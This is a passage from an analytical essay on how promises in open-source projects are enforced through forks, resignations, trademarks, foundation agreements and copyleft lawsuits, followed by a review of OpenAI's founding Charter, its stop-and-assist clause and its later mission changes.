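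The financial evidence is also inconclusive. Foster cites an analysis by Rachel Stephens, of the research firm RedMonk, which found no evidence that relicensing affected the companies' financial results. This suggests that the restrictive licences earned the companies less than they had hoped, and that the forks did not cost them much revenue.

The forks did more for the users who had relied on the promises. People who wanted an open search engine, infrastructure tool or in-memory database could still get one, with bug fixes, from someone else. Users can therefore still have the open software they were promised even when the company breaks its promise. But someone had to pay engineers to maintain each fork, and users had to decide whether to switch.

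### Forks over governance

Some forks concern who should run a project. Node.js, which lets programmers run JavaScript outside a web browser, belonged to a company called Joyent. By 2014 many of the project's main developers were frustrated by slow releases and by how much control Joyent had. Joyent set up an advisory board that autumn, but several of the developers started a fork, io.js, and released it in January 2015. The fork's technical committee made decisions in public and sought consensus. In February Joyent announced that it would help create an independent foundation for Node.js. The io.js developers voted in May to join the foundation, and the combined project released its first version in September under the Node.js name, with governance much like the fork's.

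OpenOffice was a free alternative to Microsoft Office. When Sun Microsystems opened its code in 2000, it said that an independent foundation would eventually run the project, but Sun still controlled the project when Oracle bought the company in 2010. That September, leading contributors created the Document Foundation, which they said fulfilled the original charter's promise of independence. They asked Oracle for the name OpenOffice, didn't get it, and called their fork LibreOffice. Oracle asked them to leave OpenOffice's community council because they now had a conflict of interest. The main Linux distributions switched to LibreOffice, and in 2011 Oracle gave the OpenOffice code and name to the Apache Software Foundation.

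The Document Foundation had gained the independence Sun had promised, but not the OpenOffice brand. Nearly a decade later, it published an open letter asking Apache to tell OpenOffice's users about LibreOffice, because many people were still downloading the older program, whose last major release was in 2014.

Devuan, a fork of Debian, had far less effect on its parent. In February 2014 Debian's technical committee chose systemd as the default program for starting the computer and managing its background services. Opponents thought systemd took over too many functions and left users too little choice. In November Debian's developers voted that no general resolution on the matter was necessary, and a group calling themselves the Veteran Unix Admins announced Devuan a few days later. They released a stable version in 2017. Debian kept systemd as its default, and in 2019 its developers voted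 to confirm that choice while supporting work on alternatives.

Who left seems to matter more than whether the fork survived. Devuan has survived for years, but most of Debian's developers stayed, and Devuan still takes most of its packages from Debian. The founders of io.js and LibreOffice, by contrast, included many of the people who had been doing the work on the original projects. Similarly, Foster recounts that when the graphics system XFree86 adopted an unpopular licence in 2004, its developers and the companies that used it moved to a fork called X.Org, and XFree86 died. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, but together with Redis they suggest that leaders have most to fear from a fork when they can't replace the people who might leave.

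### What would a fork of an AI developer be?

Most leading AI developers keep the weights of their best models secret. Customers can use the models but not copy them, and employees who resign can't take them along. The closest equivalent to a fork is for staff to leave and start again.

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic with them in 2021. They took their knowledge and reputations but none of OpenAI's models or computers. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, and released its first Claude model to customers in March 2023. Valkey's developers, who could copy Redis's code, needed eight days to start their fork.

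Evidence that the departure held OpenAI to its Charter is hard to find. The company had begun selling access to its models before Amodei left, and it sold much more afterward. The people who left were among those most concerned about safety, so OpenAI may have lost some of its most persistent internal critics, much as the Nigerian railway lost its most demanding customers. It is also unclear whether the departure was a punishment for a broken promise. Amodei later denied that he had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and said that he and his colleagues wanted to pursue their own vision for developing AI safely.

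The departure also created a competitor. OpenAI's Charter expressed concern that advanced AI development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions. Developers who fork a program because its owner has closed it preserve an open version, but researchers who leave an AI company because it is moving too fast can't slow it down by founding another, and they may give it a reason to hurry. The new company could still influence the old one by example, if customers and recruits came to expect better practices from both.

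Other developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have published the weights of some of their models. Anyone can keep a copy and adapt it through further training, often cheaply. If the developer later stops publishing weights, users still have the last open version, as Terraform's users did. But they can't improve it the way programmers maintained OpenTofu, by making hundreds of small changes, many of which took an afternoon. A substantially better model usually requires a new training run on thousands of chips, and the original developer may never have released the training data.

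Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights it published in 2024, took about 31 million processor hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $62 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Few volunteer groups could raise that much once, and they would need to do so repeatedly to keep up. A wealthy company or a government could afford it, as Amazon could afford OpenSearch, but it would have its own reasons and might care little about the promise the first developer broke.

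Copying weights is also a poor way to enforce a promise of restraint. Suppose a developer publishes a model with safeguards against helping to build weapons, promises to maintain them, and then weakens them in the next version. Users can keep the earlier model, but that doesn't stop others from using the new one. Someone who disliked the safeguards could also have copied the first model and trained them away.

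The remaining threat is mostly that people will leave. This could be serious, because few researchers know how to train the best models and rival companies are eager to hire them. But the threat works only if those researchers care about the promise, and resigning from an AI company in protest means giving up a salary and often unvested shares, which may be worth far more if the company breaks its promise and grows. By contrast, Redis's outside contributors could abandon the project and keep their jobs, because they worked for companies such as Amazon and Ericsson.

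## What can contributors and courts enforce in open-source projects?

Forking a project takes a lot of work, and many people who object to a broken promise would rather stay and make their leaders keep it. They can stop working, resign together, refuse money, use their control of a name, or sue. The disputes below are ordered roughly from the weakest of these methods to the strongest.

### Resigning together

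NixOS is a version of Linux built around Nix, a program for installing software. In April 2024 a group of contributors published an open letter demanding that the project's founder, Eelco Dolstra, leave the board of its foundation. They objected to his informal influence over decisions, to weak moderation, and to a weapons company's sponsorship of the project's conferences. The contributors could not vote on board members, but within days Dolstra agreed to step down. The project then wrote a constitution, and that autumn contributors elected a steering committee under it.

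In September 2025 five NixOS moderators resigned in protest at the new committee's "ongoing pattern of attempting to interfere" with their team. A reply to *A statement from members of the moderation team*, by 0x4A6F, arianvp and colleagues, mentions accusations that the committee had tried to remove moderators and appoint its own. According to *Stepping Back from the NixOS Moderation Bootstrap Process*, the moderators concluded that the constitution contained no checks on the committee's authority. They therefore had no rule to appeal to, and the committee could replace them.

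They timed their protest well, because a committee election was approaching and someone put their complaints to the candidates as a formal question. The new committee began to rebuild the moderation team, but the plan was rushed and carried out slowly. The gap in moderation probably hurt ordinary members at least as much as it hurt the committee.

A seat on the committee did not guarantee much influence either. One member gave up the second year of a two-year term that same month, explaining in Haskell for All's *Steering Committee Retrospective* (2025) that policies made no progress even when a supermajority of the committee supported them. In 2026 the Nixpkgs core team, which helped run the project's package collection, disbanded too. Its members complained that the committee micromanaged teams and lacked an instinct for "the delegation envisioned by the constitution". They had also advertised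 for new members and found only one active applicant.

Resignations worked in 2024 and failed afterwards, but this could have happened even if the constitution had not strengthened the leadership. Dolstra was one person who could end the quarrel by leaving, whereas the committee was an elected body whose members could expect voters to replace them anyway. Some contributors had also started forks in 2024, so the open letter was not the only pressure on the project.

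### Who has the administrator's password?

The maintainers of RubyGems had more documents supporting them than the NixOS moderators did. Ruby programmers install other people's code with two programs, RubyGems and Bundler, which download it from the website RubyGems.org. Ruby Central, a non-profit, ran the website and paid several of the maintainers. The maintainers administered the GitHub account that held the programs' code.

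On 9 September 2025, according to LWN, one maintainer renamed the account "Ruby Central", added the non-profit's director of open source, and removed everyone else. Further changes followed over the next nine days, and six contributors left. Ruby Central's board had approved taking control. In *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler*, Ruby Central cited its fiduciary duty and a recent increase in attacks that spread through shared code, and said it would hold the access "temporarily" while it finished new policies.

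André Arko, one of the people removed, answered in *We want to move Ruby forward* (Arko, 2025) that Ruby Central had violated the project's established policies. He also cited the agreement under which Ruby Together, an organisation that had funded the maintainers, merged with Ruby Central. In his view, the agreement plainly left the maintainers in charge of the decision. He wrote that more than six weeks after the takeover, Ruby Central had not reversed any of its "temporary" changes.

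A real security problem lay behind the quarrel. *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026) explains that Ruby Central wanted to end website access for people leaving the organisation, but this access was closely tied to GitHub permissions. Ruby Central did not have administrative control on GitHub, so it needed only one maintainer with that control to cooperate.

Money may also have played a part. Slashdot's *Open Source Turmoil* reports that the company Sidekiq withdrew a sponsorship worth $250,000 a year because Ruby Central gave the creator of Rails, a popular Ruby toolkit, a platform at its 2025 conference. This reportedly left Ruby Central dependent on Shopify, an e-commerce company, which allegedly threatened to cut its funding unless Ruby Central took full ownership of the two programs. If the allegation is true, Shopify's threat led to the takeover, which the maintainers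 had failed to prevent by threatening to stop work.

The removed maintainers did not get their old positions back. According to chmaynard's *Ruby Central's Removal of Maintainers Sparks Community Backlash and Alternative Service Development*, Ruby Central transferred the code to the team that develops the Ruby language, which had never controlled it, and former contributors began work on an alternative website called gem.coop. Outsiders would have had trouble predicting this. LWN points out that GitHub shows people's roles only to members of an organisation who can change its code, so the public can't check who has the power to ignore a project's published policies.

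### Turning down a grant

People inside an organisation can also refuse money that comes with conditions its charter forbids. The Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the Python programming language, did so in October 2025, when it turned down $1.5 million it had applied for from the US National Science Foundation to improve the security of Python's packages. The agency had recommended the project for funding.

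The terms of the grant then turned out to require the Python Software Foundation to promise not to run programmes that "advance or promote DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion], or discriminatory equity ideology" in violation of federal anti-discrimination laws. TechRadar's *Python rejects $1.5m US government grant* reports that the promise covered all the foundation's work, including work the grant did not fund. The foundation's mission statement commits it to supporting "a diverse and international community of Python programmers". The foundation withdrew its application and explained in *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal* that it had put its community and shared values ahead of the new revenue.

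This is one of the clearest examples of a promise kept at a cost. The foundation's entire annual budget was below $6 million (Willison 2025, *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal*), so the grant was worth at least a quarter of a year's spending. The foundation could also have signed and relied on a convenient reinterpretation, arguing that the condition did not affect its programmes because they were lawful.

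However, that reading would have been risky. If the government disagreed, it could claw back the grant, including money the foundation had already spent. A cautious board with no interest in diversity might have turned down the same terms. The mission statement and the financial risk were both reasons to refuse, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the decision. The board also seems to have believed in the mission, so its decision is weak evidence of how directors who did not would act.

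### The company that wanted its project back

NATS is a program that passes messages between parts of large computer systems. In 2018 Synadia, a company founded by NATS's creator, Derek Collison, donated the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a branch of the Linux Foundation. Seven years later Synadia asked for the project back, demanding the website's domain name and the code repository. It planned to release NATS under a less permissive licence.

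NATS had a permissive licence, so Synadia could build a closed product without anyone's permission. CNCF told the company it could fork the code under a new name. But Synadia wanted the original name and everything attached to it, and it still had a strong claim to the name because it owned the trademark registrations.

CNCF replied in *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025) that Synadia's chief executive had committed in writing to transfer the trademarks once CNCF accepted the project. Major League Baseball then objected to the name NATS, which is also a nickname for the Washington Nationals. CNCF paid for lawyers and rejected a settlement that would have limited the community's use of the name. It let Synadia choose between renaming the project and transferring the trademarks after resolving the dispute. Synadia chose to transfer them and later accepted $10,000 from CNCF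 for its legal expenses, but it never completed the transfer.

Synadia, however, insisted that it had kept ownership of the trademark and said that NATS had "failed to thrive" under CNCF, The Stack reported in *We want it back*.

The two sides settled on 1 May 2025, a week after CNCF published its complaint. CNCF (2025) announced that Synadia would assign both trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation, while CNCF kept the domain name and repository. Collison had told Runtime, in *How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage*, that "the damage to the ecosystem and the ugliness" were not worth it.

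Bad publicity evidently mattered, but it isn't always enough, as the RubyGems case shows. CNCF was also in a much better position than the RubyGems maintainers. It already controlled the domain and the repository, so Synadia could not take over the project without CNCF's cooperation or a court order. CNCF could also show that Synadia had accepted money in connection with the transfer, which Synadia would have had trouble explaining in court. CNCF's mistake was to leave the trademarks with the donor for seven years instead of making their transfer a condition of accepting the project.

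### The KDE Free Qt Foundation

The strongest commitment device on record in open source protects Qt, a toolkit for building the windows, menus and buttons of a program. KDE, a volunteer community that makes a desktop for Linux, has depended on Qt since the 1990s. At first Qt's licence did not meet the usual definition of free software, and KDE's critics worried that Trolltech, the Norwegian company that owned Qt, could withdraw the free edition. In June 1998 Trolltech and KDE's legal association, KDE e.V., created a Norwegian foundation to prevent this.

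KDE publishes the foundation's agreements with Qt's owners. If the owner stops developing the free edition under the required licences, the foundation may release Qt under a permissive BSD-style licence or another open-source one. The owner must apply the required licences to a new version within 12 months of its release.

The penalty is well chosen because it would destroy much of the value of closing Qt. The owner sells commercial licences to companies that don't want to follow the conditions of the free edition. Knoll (2016) wrote in *New agreement with the KDE Free Qt Foundation*, on The Qt Company's blog, that this business pays for most of Qt's development. If the foundation released Qt under a BSD licence, those customers could get the same code for free. The agreement is therefore a hostage in Williamson's sense. It also solves a problem with most charters, where success raises the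 gain from breaking a promise but not the penalty. As Qt becomes more popular, the commercial business is worth more, so the owner would lose more by breaking the agreement.

Control of the foundation is just as important. Its board has two members from Qt's owner and two from KDE, and KDE's votes decide a tie. The *Software License Agreement* (2015) leaves the definition of a board decision to the foundation's statutes, so KDE's two members can act together even if the company opposes them. Schelling's house seller got around the buyer's bet by paying the third party to release the buyer from it. To do the same, Qt's owner would have to offer something to KDE, whose own software would suffer if it accepted.

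The agreements also remain valid after a buy-out, merger or bankruptcy. That was useful, because Qt has changed hands repeatedly.

| Year | Qt's owner | What it signed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Trolltech | The original agreement |
| 2004 | Trolltech | A more precise version with the same basic content |
| 2009 | Nokia | An update for the takeover and Qt's new licence |
| 2012 | Digia | A letter accepting the existing terms |
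| 2013 | Digia | A revised agreement |
| 2015 | The Qt Company | A new letter, then an agreement covering more platforms |

Renewing the agreement gave both sides a chance to bargain. The earlier agreement protected only desktop Linux and Android. According to *Qt is Guaranteed to Stay Free and Open* (Schmidt-Wischhöfer, 2016), the new one added Windows, macOS, iOS and Windows Phone, and allowed the company to update its licences. The company must keep providing the free edition for Linux and Android, but has to provide it for the other platforms only while it supports them. The foundation can also extend the protection to a platform's successor without negotiating again. Otherwise, the company could have kept its promise for an obsolete Linux display system and closed Qt for its replacement.

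The Qt Company and KDE had a serious dispute in 2020. In January, the company announced that it would reserve long-term support releases, which receive fixes for years, for paying customers. In April, Olaf Schmidt-Wischhöfer, one of KDE's two board members, told the community that the company was under financial pressure from the pandemic and was considering delaying the free edition of every release by 12 months. He said the company would reconsider only if KDE made concessions elsewhere. The company answered that the discussion did not reflect its views or plans. The two sides had already been negotiating for two years, according to *QT, KDE and Corona (maybe)*, a commentary from ifrOSS, a German institute that specialises in open-source law.

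The company never imposed the general delay, and it released Qt 6 to everyone at once in December 2020. It did carry out its plan for long-term support. From January 2021, paying customers received new fixes for Qt 5.15 about a year before everyone else. KDE's developers assembled their own collection of fixes in the meantime.

Qt's agreement seems to have constrained the company, even though none of Qt's owners has triggered the penalty. The company wanted more revenue and delayed the free releases by about the 12 months the agreement allowed, and any delay it considered in April reportedly stopped at the same point. Without that limit, an owner would have had no obvious reason to choose a year. The agreement did nothing to prevent inconvenience within those 12 months.

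The penalty would also hurt KDE, since few companies would keep funding a toolkit they could no longer sell exclusively. An owner might therefore doubt that KDE would use it. But Terrier (2020), in *Changes to Qt offering*, quotes Thiago Macieira, a Qt developer at Intel, who pointed out that the foundation does not have to give the code to everyone. It could license Qt to a single company, which would then have a commercial reason to continue the work.

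### How a licence binds strangers

KDE and CNCF each had an agreement with the company they wanted to restrain. Copyleft also binds companies that have never dealt with a program's authors. A manufacturer that wants to put Linux in a television needs the copyright holders' permission, which the GPL gives only if the manufacturer passes on the source code. If it doesn't, it has no right to distribute Linux, and the copyright holders can ask a court to stop it. In a 2008 case about model railway software, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a US appeals court confirmed that copyright holders can enforce the terms of an open-source licence this way.

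Stallman's manifesto does not bind anyone in this way. A manufacturer needs his permission to copy a program he wrote, but it is free to ignore his opinions. A charter does not bind anyone either, unless its drafters connect it to something other people need, such as permission to copy code.

Only copyright holders can enforce copyright, and many of them are volunteers who don't want to sue anyone. The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a US non-profit, is trying to establish that an ordinary customer can also demand the source code.

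SFC bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it contained Linux but came with no source code. According to SFC's complaint, as PPC Land recounts in *The Vizio open source trial*, Vizio then supplied six supposedly complete versions of the code, none of which would fully compile into a working program. It stopped replying in 2020, and SFC sued in October 2021. Vizio had good reason to resist, because owners who could change the software might switch off the data collection. In 2022 it made a gross profit of nearly $300 million from advertising and viewers' data, compared with $15 million from hardware.

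SFC argues that the GPL is also a contract, and that buyers can enforce it as "third-party beneficiaries", people the contracting parties meant to benefit. Vizio replied that only copyright holders could enforce the licence, and quoted SFC's own president saying much the same. In 2022 a federal judge rejected Vizio's argument that copyright law displaced the contract claim, and sent the case back to a Californian court. She reasoned that copyright gives nobody a right to receive source code, and that the duty to provide it is best seen as a contractual promise.

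That reasoning helped SFC but could hurt other enforcers. Breaking a contractual promise is usually not copyright infringement, so copyright holders might lose their most powerful remedy if courts generally accepted her description. However, she was deciding only which court should hear the case, and *Jacobsen* supports the opposite view.

In the *Order Denying Vizio Motion for Summary Judgement* (2023), Judge Sandy Leal of the Orange County Superior Court in California refused to decide the case for Vizio without a trial. On 4 December 2025, she tentatively ruled that Vizio owed SFC the code for a simpler reason. A menu on Vizio's televisions offered the code to anyone who asked, and an SFC employee had asked for it. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) explains that she was inclined to find that this request had created a direct contract.

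Later that month Leal ruled for Vizio on a narrower question. The GPL's second version, which covers Linux, defines source code to include "the scripts used to control compilation and installation". *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), in the Orange County Superior Court, held that Vizio must let people obtain the code and revise it for use elsewhere, but need not let them reinstall it on the television in a way that keeps the television working properly. Leal wrote that the license's authors could easily have added that requirement if they had wanted it.

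Software Freedom Conservancy responded that it would keep arguing for the installation scripts and denied ever claiming that a modified television must keep working. Corbet (2026) describes in *GPLv2 and installation requirements* how Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, celebrated the ruling. Manufacturers have long sold devices that contain copyleft code but refuse to run modified versions of it, and version 3 of the GPL, released in 2007, explicitly restricts this practice. Anyone who wants a court to enforce a document's purpose should evidently write that purpose into specific duties.

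The latest ruling, from 17 February 2026, sent the case to trial. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, Leal considered customers' rights unsettled, partly because the evidence about the licence's intent was in dispute. The claim of a direct contract also needed a trial, since the parties disagreed about who had requested the code and when. SFC's tentative victory in December therefore did not become final. The trial was due in August 2026, but SFC now lists it for late 2026. If SFC wins, it may struggle to prove a financial loss, but the court could still order Vizio to hand over the code.

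### When contributors have a lever

In the disputes where enforcement worked, someone outside the leadership controlled something the leaders needed and could not easily replace. KDE's representatives could give away the code that Qt's owner was selling, and CNCF had the domain name and repository that Synadia wanted. Nobody can legally sell a television that runs Linux without permission from its copyright holders. The NixOS moderators and the RubyGems maintainers had skills, public sympathy and plausible complaints, but the leaders could carry on without them, even if badly.

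It also helped to have an organisation that could hold legal rights. KDE e.V. could sign an agreement with Trolltech and appoint people to enforce it through three changes of owner. A loose group of maintainers can't easily do that, and may not agree on who its members are. The best document the RubyGems maintainers had was a merger agreement between two organisations, one of which no longer existed separately and so couldn't enforce it.

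The people defending a promise do not always hold these assets. Ruby Central won largely because one administrator was willing to use his access on its behalf, and Synadia used its trademark registrations to try to undo a donation. Founders who want outsiders to trust a charter therefore have to decide who should hold the asset as well as what the charter should promise. Trolltech did this in 1998, while it still needed KDE's goodwill. Ten years later, it would have been much harder to persuade Nokia to give KDE the deciding vote.

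## What has become of AI developers' founding charters?

Like Trolltech in 1998, OpenAI needed goodwill when it started, in its case from donors and from researchers who could have earned more elsewhere. But it gave them only promises. It made the early ones in a founding announcement in December 2015 and in the Charter of April 2018. Neither text contains a penalty or a procedure for changing it.

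### The 2015 announcement and the tax returns

In 2015 OpenAI's founders announced a non-profit research company that would try to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work and share any patents with the world.

Training large models cost more than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, capped its investors' returns, and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The non-profit still controlled the subsidiary, so OpenAI could argue that its mission came before investors' wishes. But once it had offered investors a return, OpenAI was constrained by the need to generate one.

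OpenAI kept the phrase in its tax returns for years anyway. US charities must describe their mission every year to the Internal Revenue Service, which can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) extracts the wording from the returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Return for | Change in the wording |
|---|---|
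| 2016 | Original text: OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" and openly share its plans |
| 2018 | Drops the sentence about working in a larger community and sharing plans |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will build general-purpose AI itself, and "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
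| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence: the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement made headlines in early 2026. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the word had been in every earlier return, but it appeared only in those for 2022 and 2023. The phrase "safe AI technology" did appear in every return until 2024. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, thought it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety because the mission didn't mention it.

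OpenAI defends the change by saying the new wording serves the same goal. The 2018 Charter partly supports this, because its mission statement is almost identical to the one in the 2024 tax return and also lacks the word "safely". But the Charter goes on to say that OpenAI will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and the tax return doesn't.

OpenAI also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from its 2024 tax return, though it had been in all the others. The change was arguably overdue, because OpenAI had reinterpreted that promise in 2019 and spent five years repeating words that no longer described its finances.

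### The Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It then made commitments under four headings.

OpenAI promised, under "Broadly distributed benefits", to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Outsiders can hardly check whether it keeps this promise. When OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of War in February 2026, some users boycotted ChatGPT (Euronews, 2026). Supporters could reply that strengthening a democracy's defences benefits humanity, and nothing in the Charter would settle the argument.

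The same heading contains a promise that sounds easier to check, to "diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest". *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, cites court filings showing that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has over $2 billion in personal stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman, the company's president and one other director also hold shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. These conflicts are large, but OpenAI never promised to avoid conflicts, and it could say that a director who stays out of the relevant decision has minimized one. This makes the promise hard to check, like Schelling's example of an agreement to stimulate exports "as much as possible".

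OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". For some years this had contractual force. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the for-profit subsidiary's operating agreement put its duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. According to the coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), profit is now subordinate to the mission only in decisions about safety and security.

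In the "Technical leadership" section of its charter, OpenAI committed to being on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it thought that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. OpenAI has kept this promise, but any company that wanted customers would have done the same without a charter.

The last heading, "Cooperative orientation", covers working with other institutions and providing "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". In 2018 that included publishing most of OpenAI's research, but the Charter said "safety and security concerns" would reduce this over time, so OpenAI didn't break the Charter by publishing less. However, the technical report released with GPT-4 in 2023 left out the model's size, design and training data, citing both safety implications and "the competitive landscape". The Charter had not allowed for competition as a reason to publish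 less. This is a fairly mild case of reinterpretation, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

The remaining part, "Long-term safety", contains a general promise to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and the most unusual sentence in the document.

### The stop-and-assist clause

To keep the last stages of AGI development from becoming a race, OpenAI's leaders promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. They would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

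Few companies have promised, as the Charter does, to help a rival win. The promise is much less definite when applied than it looks on paper, where a probability and a deadline make it seem more definite than most of the Charter.

One difficulty is what "success" means. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals each have a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, independently of each other. If success means building AGI at all, both rivals have a better-than-even chance. If it means building AGI first, neither does. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is

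1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94 per cent,

and each is equally likely to be first, so each has a chance of about 31 per cent. On this reading, AGI could be nearly certain to arrive without anybody triggering the clause. The words "before we do" give the stricter reading some support. And the more evenly matched the competitors are, which is when a race is most dangerous, the less likely the stricter trigger is to be met.

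Other terms are no clearer. OpenAI did not explain what makes a project value-aligned, whether "stop competing" means closing ChatGPT or only ending the training of new models, or which project it would help if two qualified. The charter gives the two-year trigger only as an example of what "might" be typical.

The Charter also doesn't name anyone to decide these questions, so OpenAI's leaders decide them, and they would lose the most by stopping. In 2018 they would have given up a research programme with no product. By April 2026 the company was worth about $800 billion, by Euronews's figures. In the simple model, G had grown enormously, while the penalty for escape was still mostly embarrassment.

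In March 2026, the essay *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* argued that OpenAI had met its charter's condition and should stop competing. According to daily.dev's summary, the argument rests on Altman's own forecasts, which now put AGI about two years away, and on public leaderboards, where OpenAI's best models ranked below those of Anthropic and Google.

The essay shows that OpenAI is in an awkward position, but it doesn't quite establish its conclusion. A forecast that somebody will build AGI within two years doesn't imply that a particular rival has a better-than-even chance of doing so. Leaderboards compare released models, often on small margins that change within months, and reveal little about who will build AGI first. The argument also depends on Anthropic or Google counting as value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI might have trouble denying this of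 Anthropic, at least. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down in September 2026, Altman backed him and said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

The better criticism is that nobody could say what evidence would satisfy the clause. If OpenAI had wanted others to rely on the clause, it could have chosen a cruder test and an outside judge, such as a panel that votes each year on whether any rival qualifies.

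### Would it be legal to stop competing?

Altman's support for slowing down led to a lawsuit within a week. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on 18 September, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed on 12 September to slow development, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind each responded in agreement. They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

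Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations between companies. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for an exemption or for regulation. President Donald Trump has rejected calls for regulation.

The suit is not about the Charter, and public statements of agreement may be weak evidence of an illegal deal. But the stop-and-assist clause goes well beyond a slowdown, because one of the largest competitors in a market would stop competing and help another. The part of US antitrust law at issue concerns agreements between companies, so OpenAI would be safer if it stopped on its own. Assisting the rival without an agreement would be harder, and the Charter expressly anticipates "case-by-case agreements". For a merger,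 regulators would at least have a recognised review process.

The legal risk also gives OpenAI a respectable reason not to follow the clause. The company could say that its lawyers had advised against stopping, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it would otherwise have stopped.

### Is the clause still in force?

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They include no stop-and-assist clause. The nearest equivalent is a statement that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The statement specifies no condition that would trigger this collaboration, and OpenAI doesn't promise to stop competing with anyone.

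Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observed that the 2018 Charter focused on safety and long-term risk, while the new text gives more attention to economic benefits and the distribution of power. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* read the principle of adaptability as reserving the right to change course. Altman did promise to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Yet his post, the most obvious occasion for such transparency, does not mention the Charter or explain what became of it.

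On 24 June 2026, two months after Altman's post, OpenAI's website still carried the whole Charter, including the stop-and-assist clause, as a description of "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". Some press reports had described the clause as removed, which was wrong, or at least premature.

OpenAI had a legal reason to keep the Charter published. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained promises about it before agreeing not to oppose the 2025 restructuring. In the memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) went slightly further, listing the PBC's use of those principles among the commitments the department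 had secured.

People who followed the negotiations disagree about how much this achieved. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with a lawyer involved in the Not For Private Gain campaign, includes a summary that lists the clause as preserved. Not For Private Gain welcomed the concession and thought it recommitted OpenAI to stopping under certain circumstances. But the coalition said the clause would bind the company legally only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't there. The California memorandum has another gap. It requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the PBC's mission, but the notice requirement doesn't mention the Charter.

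OpenAI has been citing the newer document. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced its public policy agenda by describing its work as "guided by five core principles", with a link to Altman's post. That September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it remained committed to stop-and-assist, and to describe any preparations. The coalition probably would not have asked if OpenAI had made its position clear.

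The clause therefore remains part of a published charter that OpenAI has never repealed and has acknowledged in an agreement with a state government. In practice, *Our principles* has taken over much of the Charter's role, so the clause is best described as partly superseded but not withdrawn. Outsiders should not count on it, but they can still fairly quote it when asking OpenAI to explain itself.

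OpenAI's view of competition has also changed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power". They also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. This would restrain every developer, which suits OpenAI better than a promise to step aside for one. Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as an elaborate way of saying that there are no limits. Whether he is right depends on who sets the limits, a question the Charter also left open.

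### What counted as AGI in the Microsoft contract?

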